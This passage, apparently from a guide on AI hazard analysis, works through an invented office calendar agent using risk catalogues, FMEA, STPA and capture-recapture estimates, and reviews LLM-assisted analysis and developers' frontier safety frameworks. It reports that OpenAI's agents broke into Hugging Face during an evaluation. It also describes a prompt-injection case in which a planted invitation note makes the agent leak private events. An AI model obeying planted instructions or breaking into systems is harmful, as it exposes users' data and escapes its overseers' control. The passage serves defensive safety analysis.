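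The first experiment involved 18 master's students who knew almost nothing about air traffic and worked in pairs. Labunets reports that five pairs used an air traffic management catalogue with 32 threats and 155 pages. The other four used a general catalogue from the German Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. The pairs using the air traffic catalogue identified slightly better threats (3.33 against 3.08) and proposed slightly worse protective measures (3.27 against 3.58), but neither difference was statistically significant.

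Even so, the students considered the special catalogue more useful. The abstract of *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) reports that they also found it easier to use, but the scores in the thesis show no such difference. With nine pairs, the experiment could have missed a real difference in quality, so a team shouldn't conclude that the choice of catalogue doesn't matter.

In the second experiment, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies worked alone. Some had either the special or the general catalogue.

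| Participants | Catalogue | Average score for threats | Average score for protective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 without security expertise | Yes | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 with security expertise | No | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 4 with security expertise | Yes | 4.12 | 3.75 |

The most encouraging result for catalogues came from the people with security expertise, who did much better with a catalogue than without one. The difference was statistically significant even though the groups were tiny.

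The published accounts differ on how well people without security expertise did with a catalogue. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) state in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* that non-experts with a catalogue found threats and measures of the same quality as security experts without one. In the thesis, Labunets tested whether the two groups' scores were equivalent to within 0.7 points and could not establish that they were. The scores did not differ significantly, but with groups of five and six that is weak evidence that they were the same. Both averages were also between "poor" and "fair", so matching the experts would not have meant that the non-experts did well.

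These results are relevant to AI because the experts were largely judging whether participants had adapted general ideas to this particular control tower. Under the scoring guide, a list of threats was "good" if it was specific to the scenario and "poor" if it was not. One expert gave the best analysis a top mark because it alone included a threat particular to air traffic, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. A catalogue seems to have helped most when its reader could already tell which entries mattered.

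Every participant had a method and most also had a catalogue, so the experiments did not test a catalogue on its own. Labunets cites an earlier study that did test this, for requirements such as a program's speed and security. In that study, people who combined a catalogue with a systematic method did significantly better than people who used only one.

### Running a catalogue past the calendar agent

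A team can combine its own hazard analysis with a generic risk catalogue by deriving the hazards first and then going through the catalogue. For each entry, the team asks how that kind of harm or attack could occur in this system, and records one of three answers. If the answer is "already covered", the team cites the hazard or table row that covers it. If it is "not applicable", the team gives a reason that someone can check against the system description. If it is "newly found", the team takes the entry back into the analysis.

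Reviewing a large catalogue entry by entry can use up the time a team needs for the analysis. If each subdomain took ten minutes to review, the repository's 24 subdomains would take four hours. Its 1,725 entries would take about 144 hours, even at five minutes each. The team can start with the subdomains and look up individual entries only when they have a question about a subdomain.

The analysis should also record the name of each catalogue entry and the version of the catalogue. The version matters because a catalogue can change considerably between releases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine new frameworks and about 200 new categories in a single release. Entry names are more reliable than numbers because the repository's paper and website swap the numbers for fraud and cyberattacks.

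The table applies the procedure to six of the subdomains.

| Catalogue entry | Answer | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of privacy | Already covered | Hazard H-1, an email with details of an event that does not involve the recipient |
| Unequal performance across groups | Already covered | The failure mode analysis found a leak rate of one email in 40 for a user with frequent hospital visits, against one in 1,000 overall |
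| Multi-agent risks | Already covered | Hazard H-4, two agents that keep moving the same meeting |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Not applicable | The agent writes short notices to attendees and publishes nothing |
| Cyberattacks and weapons development | Not applicable | The three tools cannot run code or open websites; the team must reopen this entry if the agent gets a tool that can |
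| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Newly found | An invitation can contain instructions that the model follows |

The office's description of the agent had noted that outsiders can send invitations and that an invitation could contain planted instructions. The analysts had concentrated on accidents, and none of the later hazard tables covered this risk. The catalogue entry prompted them to return to it.

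The team analyses the attack by tracing it through the system. Suppose an outsider sends an invitation with a note asking for a reply that lists all the user's events that day. The listing tool passes the note to the model with everything else, the model may treat it as an instruction, and the email tool accepts the outsider's address. The hazard is still H-1, because details of the user's events reach someone who has no part in them.

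Although the hazard is the same, the new cause undermines some of the safeguards. The office might have limited emails to people attending the meeting in question, but the outsider is attending it. The estimate of one leak in 1,000 emails doesn't apply either, because an attacker can send the same invitation to everyone in the company. The data-flow rule that Doshi and colleagues proposed would still work if a separate program enforced it, since the outsider is not attending the medical appointment. The team should also check what else a planted instruction could do, such as cancel the appointment. The catalogue entry lists "vulnerabilities" and "system manipulation", and the team had to work out the rest.

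"Already covered" is the answer most likely to hide a mistake. For example, the repository's definition of multi-agent risks includes cascading failures as well as conflict. Suppose one agent moves a meeting with five attendees, and the new time clashes with something in each of their calendars. Their agents then move five other meetings, which causes more clashes. This might disrupt the morning for half the office, but H-4 does not quite describe it because no two agents are in conflict over a meeting. A team that marked the entry as covered after seeing the words "multi-agent" would miss this problem. Somebody who did not write the analysis should therefore read each full definition and check the pointers.

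### Why guide words are different

Hazard analysis methods also contain general lists, such as aviation's guide words, the four prompts of System-Theoretic Process Analysis and the question lists for medical devices. None of these was written with a calendar agent in mind, so it may seem inconsistent to rely on them while being wary of catalogues.

But a guide word is useful only when the analyst applies it to something. When applying "late" to "notify attendees", the analyst asks when a late email would matter, and the answer, such as "the attendee has already left for the old location", is specific to this agent. A catalogue entry like "privacy leakage" already looks like a finding, so somebody can copy it into a table without looking at the calendar.

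The distinction between catalogues and guide words depends on how people use them. The procedure above turns catalogue entries into questions, which makes them work much more like guide words. An analyst can also use guide words mechanically, for example by repeatedly writing "not applicable" beside "late" without thinking about it.

Each kind of list also makes up for a weakness in the other. Guide words do not suggest what people value, but a catalogue of harms can remind the team of a value it forgot. Guide words can then help the team work out how the agent might violate that value.

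### Starting with the list instead

Many teams will want to begin with the catalogue because a list is less daunting than a blank page, but doing so risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A team that starts with 24 headings may look for one hazard under each and stop when every heading has one. It might then miss the hazard of two agents undoing each other's work if its catalogue is one of the many without an entry on multi-agent risks.

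In the air traffic experiments, no group derived its threats first and consulted the catalogue afterwards, so the evidence on this point is only anecdotal. One professional who worked without a catalogue watched colleagues nearby get lost in the general catalogue and return to "the same two or three items". Participants with security expertise preferred to start from their own experience and then check the catalogue for anything they had forgotten, while those without that expertise called the catalogue a good starting point.

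That difference is a reasonable argument for letting beginners see a list early. A person who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to derive it from a tool description. Doing the analysis first also creates a bias, because a team that has spent weeks on it will be inclined to find that the catalogue adds nothing.

A team can limit both problems by using different lists at different times. A list of harms is useful when the team is first deciding what people could lose, and it is unlikely to restrict the team's ideas about causes. The team can leave lists of causes and attacks until it has traced causes and attacks itself. If a beginner needs the list of attacks sooner, one person can work through it while another derives hazards from the system description. Neither should see the other's results until both have finished.

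## Checking whether the analysis missed anything important

A team that has derived its hazards and gone through a catalogue still can't tell from its own list what is missing. Researchers have looked for gaps by having two teams analyse the same system, and by comparing a team's list with problems people had already reported. The best evidence, from hospitals and clinics, suggests that a single competent analysis misses a lot.

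### Two teams, two lists

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams of staff from a pair of English teaching hospitals. Each team carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into much the same steps, and each listed 50 ways it could fail, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have worked on different problems first.

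Different methods can find different risks in the same system. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops for a London service that looks after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other used a quicker method called SWIFT, in which facilitators ask "what if?" about each step, and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further work, but none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and one, recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

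Each workshop had five participants, none of whom had used either method before. The FMEA workshop lasted six hours, which is shorter than many guides recommend, and the SWIFT workshop lasted only two. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the people or the time available, not the method. But an office doing its own analysis would probably face similar limits, and Potts and colleagues point out that a structured method is supposed to make the result depend less on who takes part.

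### Comparing the lists with what went wrong

Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic teams' lists with three years of reports in the hospitals' incident database. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, and in two a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route.

The teams could easily have identified an omitted dose as a possible failure by applying the guide word "none" to "give the dose". Searching the incident database would also have revealed it, because the reports dated from before their analysis. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use audits and incident reports as well as their own experience.

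The comparison covered only 22 incidents, and staff report only a small part of what goes wrong, so it does not show that FMEA finds 59 per cent of hazards. In one study the researchers cite, reporting systems picked up about 6 per cent of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records. A failure that nobody notices could be missing from both the database and the teams' lists. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to review the results, but only three replied. One noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

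The warfarin service had a wider set of records, including investigations of incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of its governance board. These records showed poor communication with family doctors and other services, and problems with how the blood-testing machine was chosen and checked. Both workshops largely missed these problems. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the format.

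Potts and colleagues trace much of this to the task diagram both groups used. It covered only what the service controlled directly, whereas the incident investigations and interviews suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. A team that limits its analysis to the AI model makes the same mistake. The researchers advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. For the calendar agent, the clinic's booking software is out of scope, but the team should keep "the clinic does not know about the new time" on its list.

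### Which method finds more

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) more directly. The experiment, at the University of Stuttgart, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, so no method always had the easiest system or the best students. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. After training in each method, a group had two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

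| Method | Average share of the requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The first figure, which the researchers call "recall", seems to be each method's share of all the requirements the groups reported, since the three averages add up to 100 per cent. Recall usually means the proportion of everything there is to find, but the researchers could only compare each report with what all the groups had reported. STPA's 44 per cent therefore shows that it produced the most requirements, but not what proportion of the requirements the systems needed it found.

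By this measure, the students produced about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but took about a quarter longer. That supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more, but not their claim that it does so at lower cost. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have produced more with extra time.

The result is based on nine student reports, and nobody checked whether the additional requirements were important or would have prevented an accident. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because they start from an unwanted event that the analyst has already chosen. The researchers had some interest in the outcome, since they have built a software tool for STPA. The experiment is a reasonable argument for using STPA on a system that depends heavily on software, but a weak one for using it alone, since even the two-hour workshop at the warfarin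 service identified risks that the six-hour one had missed.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The overlap between two teams' hazard lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Zoologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one team finds 30 hazards in the calendar agent and another finds 24, and that 12 are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 24 hazards, or half. If it has also found half of all the hazards there are, then its 30 must be half of the total:

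total ≈ 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, so about 18 are still missing.

For the two antibiotic teams, the same formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which they found 83 between them. Potts and colleagues themselves estimated about 190 risks for the warfarin service, using a slightly adjusted formula and counting each partial match as half a match. The two workshops had found roughly 110 of them. In both studies, each team found about a third of the estimated total, and the two together found less than 60 per cent.

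Even these estimates are probably too low. The formula assumes that the hazards one team finds are no more likely than any others to be found by the second team, which is false when the teams share blind spots. Suppose the calendar agent's description leaves out other people's agents, and both teams therefore miss 20 further hazards involving those agents. Their lists contain 30 and 24 hazards with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 80. Hygiene at the warfarin clinics is a real example of something neither group raised.

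The estimate is also too low when some hazards are much easier to find than others. If a system has 10 obvious hazards that every team finds and 90 obscure ones that each team has a 1 in 10 chance of finding, two teams would each list about 19 hazards, and about 11 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 33 instead of 100. When two teams' lists largely agree, it may be only because both teams found the obvious hazards.

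Differences in wording can instead raise the estimate. One team might write "the email names the clinic" and the other "the email reveals a private appointment". If the person comparing the lists treats these as different hazards, the overlap shrinks. With 8 shared hazards instead of 12, the estimate in the example rises from 60 to 90. Even the two researchers who compared the warfarin lists agreed only moderately at first on which risks matched. A team should therefore give a range rather than a single figure. It can use that range as a reason to keep looking, but not as proof that it can stop.

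Entries that appear on only one list are often more useful than the estimate. If only one team thought of the undelivered interview email, the other team should ask why it didn't. It may have assumed that every tool reports its own failures correctly, in which case it should also check what happens when the calendar tool wrongly reports that it has moved an event.

Comparing two teams' analyses reveals more omissions if the teams have less in common. Each team could talk to different users, then write its own description of the system and use a different method. A full second analysis roughly doubles the cost, so an office might repeat only the part where a mistake would do the most harm, such as notifying attendees.

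### Language models as analysts

A language model could act as a cheap second team. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help apply STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers then used the model to merge similar hazards into 50, choosing the level of detail themselves.

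One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Another was that the system had no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard and would apply to almost any online service. Hong and colleagues present their work as a position paper with one worked example. The example shows how much a model can produce, but they did not compare the results with an expert's list, so it does not show how much of the output is right or what is missing. They also warn that developers could rely on the model too heavily and end up with a superficial analysis.

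*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stops the model from skipping steps. The model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For each control action, an ordinary program then creates four entries, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees that the model addresses all four for every control action, but only for the controllers it proposed, which might not include Bob's agent.

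The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number of unsafe control actions it identified per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The longer lists might be more thorough or just more repetitive, and no safety expert has scored them.

They also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included an unnoticed change of model version and a system description altered to steer the analysis. From these hazards, they derived rules for running such tools. They also added 21 separate principles for how the model should write an analysis. In a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard, these principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

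That is a large improvement, but Tetteh and colleagues wrote the scoring guide themselves, and it rewards good practice, not the discovery of real hazards. They also scored the analyses by searching for phrases that match the tool's own principles. A language model's verdicts on the same analyses agreed only modestly with the phrase matching (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They say they have no comparison with human experts yet.

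*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experts. Its 3,000 cases come from car industry projects, and all involve a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. Certified safety engineers had described the hazard in each case and rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Under the car industry's safety standard, these ratings determine a class that sets how strict the development must be.

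Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempted the same work on a test set of 1,000 cases. A tenth model graded their descriptions, and its grades correlated strongly with engineers' grades on a sample of 180. The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the given situation. The researchers say the models' hazard descriptions were often plausible, but a plausible description with the wrong chain of events could easily mislead a hurried reviewer.

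The models were also poor at choosing the safety class. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, with rare classes counting as much as common ones. The models made one serious error more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. Of the cases that the engineers had placed in a class with special safety requirements, they judged 41 per cent to need none, up from 15 per cent. Many mistakes came from misjudging how easily people could avoid the harm, as Boeing did with its pilots.

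Even this benchmark does not test whether a model can find a hazard that a team missed, because every case starts by stating the malfunction. It also covers only one malfunction, so the results could differ for another kind of system.

Two studies of security risks are slightly more encouraging, though both predate the current models and neither concerned accidents. In *Beyond Words* (2024), human experts were more accurate, but the models' analyses were more comprehensive, and only the models added risks that were missing from the reference answers. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (2024), a general model did worse than the experts, but a model with additional training on the task beat six of the seven experts.

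The evidence supports using a model to suggest hazards, but not to decide how serious they are or whether the list is complete. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, proposes treating everything a model writes as a candidate. Each item would need a link to its source, and an expert would accept or reject it and record why. The office could do the same after finishing its own list. It should discard duplicates and spurious entries before comparing the two lists with the capture-recapture formula, because every spurious entry inflates the estimate.

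### Signs of a weak analysis

A reviewer often has only one analysis to judge and no second team. The following checks take an hour or two and catch the most common weaknesses.

| What to check | Sign of failure | What the calendar agent's analysis should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the product's name with another product's | The hazards still make sense | "An email about a moved meeting contains the title of an event that the recipient is not attending" |
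| Follow a severe hazard to a requirement and then to a test | The trail stops, or the test checks something else | The leak, the rule about what each recipient may see, and a test in which a private appointment clashes with a meeting |
| Ask for the assumptions | Nobody has written them down | "The agent cannot edit other people's calendars", with the name of the person who checks it |
| Look for a hazard in which every part works | Every hazard starts with a failed part | Two agents that keep moving the same meeting |
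| Look for rejected entries | The team rejected nothing, or gave no reasons | "Pollution of the information ecosystem: not applicable, because the agent publishes nothing" |

If the listed hazards would fit any product, someone probably copied them from a catalogue. The team may still have done some useful analysis, so the reviewer should ask how one of these hazards would occur in this system. If nobody on the team can explain this, they have barely started the analysis.

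Tracing a hazard to its test often fails at a requirement too vague to test, such as "the agent shall handle personal data appropriately". The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built flags vague words like "adequate" and "timely" as errors, and its principles call for each requirement to have a responsible controller and a way to verify it. A reviewer can apply the same standard by hand, rejecting "notify attendees promptly" but accepting the ordering rule that Doshi and colleagues derived from it. It also helps to trace a few tests back to their hazards, because a test that leads to no hazard may be left over from a deleted one.

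A reviewer can question an assumption only if the team has recorded it, and an analysis that lists none has still made some.

If every hazard starts with a failed part, the team has probably examined only the components. That might be enough for a very simple device, but not for the calendar agent.

Rejected entries show that the team considered more than it kept. But a language model can write convincing reasons for rejecting anything, so the reviewer should ask a member of the team to defend two or three of the rejections. Some entries may also appear rejected although no decision was made. In one of the runs by Tetteh and colleagues, a model's answers for eight entries were cut short, and the tool recorded these entries as "not applicable". The tool keeps a trace of such cases, but a reviewer who only counted empty entries would mistake them for considered rejections.

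An analysis can pass all five checks and still miss something serious. The hospital teams' lists would have passed the first check because they described particular steps in giving particular drugs, but neither list included omitted doses. A reviewer should therefore write down a few hazards from the system description before reading the team's list. If the team missed a severe one, the reviewer should find out why before looking at anything else.

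### When to repeat the analysis

Shebl and colleagues warn that the results of an FMEA in healthcare are usually short-lived, because guidelines, technology and staff keep changing. An AI agent can change faster than a hospital ward, sometimes in an afternoon. The table lists the changes after which the analysis should be reopened.

| Change | Example for the calendar agent | What to revisit first |
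|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | Error rates, and whether the filter catches the new model's errors |
| New prompt | The office tells the agent to explain every change politely | Hazards that involve the content of emails |
| New tool or permission | The agent can now open websites | The control structure, and entries marked "not applicable" |
| New user group | The personnel department starts using the agent | The people affected, the harms and their severity |
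| Incident or near miss | A colleague learns about a private appointment | The safeguard or assumption that failed, and similar hazards |

Teams can easily overlook the hazards of a new model version because it looks like an improvement. In their STPA of the trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues include a scenario in which data scientists trust a new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the connected services. When Boeing made the 737 MAX's MCAS function more powerful, its reassessment of the function had similar gaps.

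Tetteh and colleagues note that the company hosting a model can change it without notice, so the team may not hear about a new version. The office should keep the agent on one version where the provider allows it, and run the same set of test conflicts every week to see whether the agent's emails have changed.

If the team has linked each hazard to its assumptions, requirements and tests, it can repeat the analysis without starting again, because it can look up which entries depend on what has changed. For instance, the new instruction to explain changes politely affects the leak but not the time-zone error. A new user group usually requires more work, because it can add harms that nobody had listed. The personnel department's calendars, for example, will contain disciplinary hearings and redundancy meetings, and the people concerned have never used the agent.

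After an incident, the team should first check whether the hazard was already on its list. If it was, a safeguard failed or an estimate was wrong. If it was not, the team needs to find out what else it missed for the same reason. Suppose an attendee complains that she travelled to a meeting that the agent had cancelled. The agent's description mentions cancelling as one way to resolve a conflict, but the hazard tables deal almost entirely with meetings that move. Besides adding a row for this complaint, the team should go back through every function and control action and ask what happens when an event disappears from the calendar.

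## Models with many uses and no single system to analyse

An office can describe its calendar agent because it has one agent, with three tools and a known set of users. The company that trained the agent's language model could not have written that description, because it released a general-purpose model, one whose uses the developer does not fix in advance. The same model might draft patient summaries in one place and answer a bank's customers in another, and who it could hurt depends on products that other companies haven't built yet.

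The developer could leave the analysis to whoever builds each product. It could also look for dangers that would matter in any product, but then it would have to work from general categories again.

### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities approve one aircraft design at a time. She argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risks is intractable unless someone states the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

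On this view, a hospital could not rely on the office's assessment even if both used the same model. That seems right for most of the hazards covered so far, because they depend on a particular product's tools, data and users.

### Dangers that come before any product

Product assessments alone will miss some uses of a model, because nobody involved is willing to assess them. A person who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, will not carry out a hazard analysis. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back when it learns of the problem.

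Harm can also occur before release, when customers have no product to assess. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

A developer therefore needs a way to choose in advance which dangers to analyse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The calendar leak would probably fail on severity, and also on novelty because people were already sending embarrassing emails decades ago.

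But even these general categories depend on assumptions about use. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The definition therefore includes a user, a purpose and a baseline, much as a product assessment would.

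The two positions are closer than they look. A developer can assess a few hostile uses in advance because attackers would want them whatever products exist, but there are far too many ordinary uses to assess this way. Khlaaf's objection still applies to anyone who treats a good result on weapons tests as evidence that a model is safe in a hospital.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI tried to apply hazard analysis to a general model, Codex, which it had made by further training a language model on public code from GitHub. OpenAI's researchers discussed Codex's risks in a 2021 paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the method OpenAI had used to find and rate those risks. Khlaaf did this work at OpenAI, before she made the argument above.

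The analysis covered an API, a service through which people and programs send requests to the model. It considered only code generation, although people could also use such models for other tasks such as classification.

An analyst usually knows roughly what a system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this for Codex, so the researchers tested it first. Codex handled problems involving two or three related variables reasonably well, but struggled with four or more. It produced no correct solutions for programs whose processes must run at once without interfering with each other. It could write a single function but not a specification for an aircraft system.

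The researchers then looked for hazards under six headings: applications, alignment (whether the model does what the user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The ratings follow the US military's system safety standard, but the researchers rewrote the severity categories to include harms such as manipulation and discrimination.

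The rewritten scale's "catastrophic" level includes death, permanent total disability and "direct harm", which the paper defines broadly enough to include emotional injury and infringements of human rights. Taken literally, the scale would rank the leaked appointment alongside a death. An assessor should correct this flaw before using the scale.

The paper includes three sample entries from the analysis.

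| Hazard | Rating before controls | Proposed controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps somebody build a dangerous system, such as a weapon | 1E, catastrophic but improbable | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E, major but improbable |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B, critical and probable | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C, critical and occasional |
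| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B, critical and probable | Code-checking tools, further training, documentation | 2C, critical and occasional |

Under the paper's rules, a 2B rating means the company must stop and fix the problem immediately, while a 2C leaves the decision to senior management. The proposed controls would therefore make a large practical difference. But Khlaaf and colleagues call it an open question how much each control reduces the risk, so the last column records their expectations, not measurements.

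The weapons entry is odd because the controls lower its severity rating. Limiting requests might slow a weapons project, but it wouldn't make the finished weapon less deadly. The lower rating also doesn't change the decision, since both ratings are acceptable with management review. The "improbable" rating depended on limits Codex had in 2022. Today's coding agents don't have those limits, so anyone reusing the table should re-rate that row first.

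The analysis is most specific where OpenAI knew how people would use the model, because someone who understands how a tool is used can derive hazards from that use. Codex completed code as programmers typed, in tools such as GitHub Copilot, and the researchers worried that users would trust it too much and start "falling asleep at the wheel". They suggested highlighting generated code and adding delays to encourage people to read it. They also noticed that completing "f" as "female" could impose an assumption on the user, whereas completing "fem" that way was more reasonable.

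Other findings were much broader, for example that code generation could displace some jobs and that access to it could concentrate power. Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer would need to know who uses the model, and for what, before acting on them.

In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf criticises the earlier work because she considers its hazard sources too general to support a systematic search, and says it is unclear how to apply the assessment across many applications. Suppose a programmer used Codex to write the calendar agent's email tool. An assessor who saw the "alignment" heading might remember that the code could contain bugs, but they would need a list of the tool's functions to think of asking whether a bug could send a message to people who had declined the meeting.

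Her 2023 framework still draws on the earlier work, adapting its severity categories and using its hazard sources as a preliminary breakdown. She adds the application, the users and the other conditions of use, so that a heading such as "system design" refers to something specific.

### The European code: a fixed list and a duty to look further

The EU asks developers of the most capable models to work from a list of risks and also look for others. The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and not to AI systems, so it could cover the model inside the calendar agent but not the agent itself.

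According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a systemic risk under the Act must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either its reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

The fixed part of the code consists of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. METR lists them in a template for developers, which it based mainly on the code's third draft. The template has a separate part for how a developer discovers and assesses risks. A developer must address all four risks, even if its own experts find one uninteresting, but addressing those four is not enough.

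The developer also has to write scenarios for the risks it identifies, explaining how the model could lead to harm. In a scenario for cyber offence, for example, a criminal group with two programmers might ask the model to find a weakness in a hospital's booking software, write a program that exploits it, and then repeat the attack on 200 other hospitals. The scenario serves the same purpose as the sequence of events in a medical-device analysis. The developer can see several places to intervene, such as having the model refuse to write the program or noticing that one account is probing hundreds of hospitals.

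Signatories to the code also recognise that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the code's commitments, which require each signatory to create, implement and update a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable.

The duty to look for other risks matters because a small hazard can become a large one when thousands of companies use the same model. In the invented office, a medical detail went out about once every two years. If 10,000 similar offices used agents with the same weakness, about 5,000 details would go out every year. It is debatable whether that is significant enough to count as systemic, but it affects a fundamental right and spreads through the products built on the model. None of the four listed risks covers it, so a developer would find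 it only by looking for other risks.

### What OpenAI puts on its lists

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force and classifies similar dangers differently.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
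|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with established tests and safeguards | Systemic risk, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Part of CBRN, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category, without mature tests | Part of CBRN |
| AI that improves AI | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy, deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards | Research categories | Part of loss of control, with mostly exploratory tiers |
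| Persuasion and manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Systemic risk, with an exploratory approach |

The last row shows how a fixed list can affect which risks a developer assesses. In 2025 OpenAI handled persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. A year later it included harmful manipulation in the new framework, probably because the EU code required it. OpenAI says it is still at an early stage in assessing this risk, and that monitoring a model after deployment may work better than testing it beforehand. For this category, at least, OpenAI agrees with Khlaaf that the model alone is the wrong thing to assess.

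OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability also affect what it finds. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a testing programme, because a company can't test for something it doesn't know how to measure. But a list of hazards with the same requirement would leave out some serious harms that are hard to measure. The research categories partly fix this by including dangers that don't yet have mature tests.

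Severe harms under the new framework include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. To find such risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. These are sensible sources, but the framework doesn't describe how OpenAI uses them to produce a list of risks. The 2025 review of safety frameworks mentioned earlier found the same lack of a systematic method at several developers.

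The framework is clearer about what happens once a danger is on the list. Tests before deployment can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier, and if they can't, experts look for further evidence. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show that the model hadn't.

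Other companies also rely on such tests. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers and found that all of them planned tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training as well as before and after deployment. All three also set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. The lists can therefore lead a company to halt work on a model, provided they include the right dangers.

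### Finding hazards in training and internal use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context, so its developer can't easily make such an argument for every use. But training takes place on particular computers with particular safeguards and staff, so the developer can analyse it as one system.

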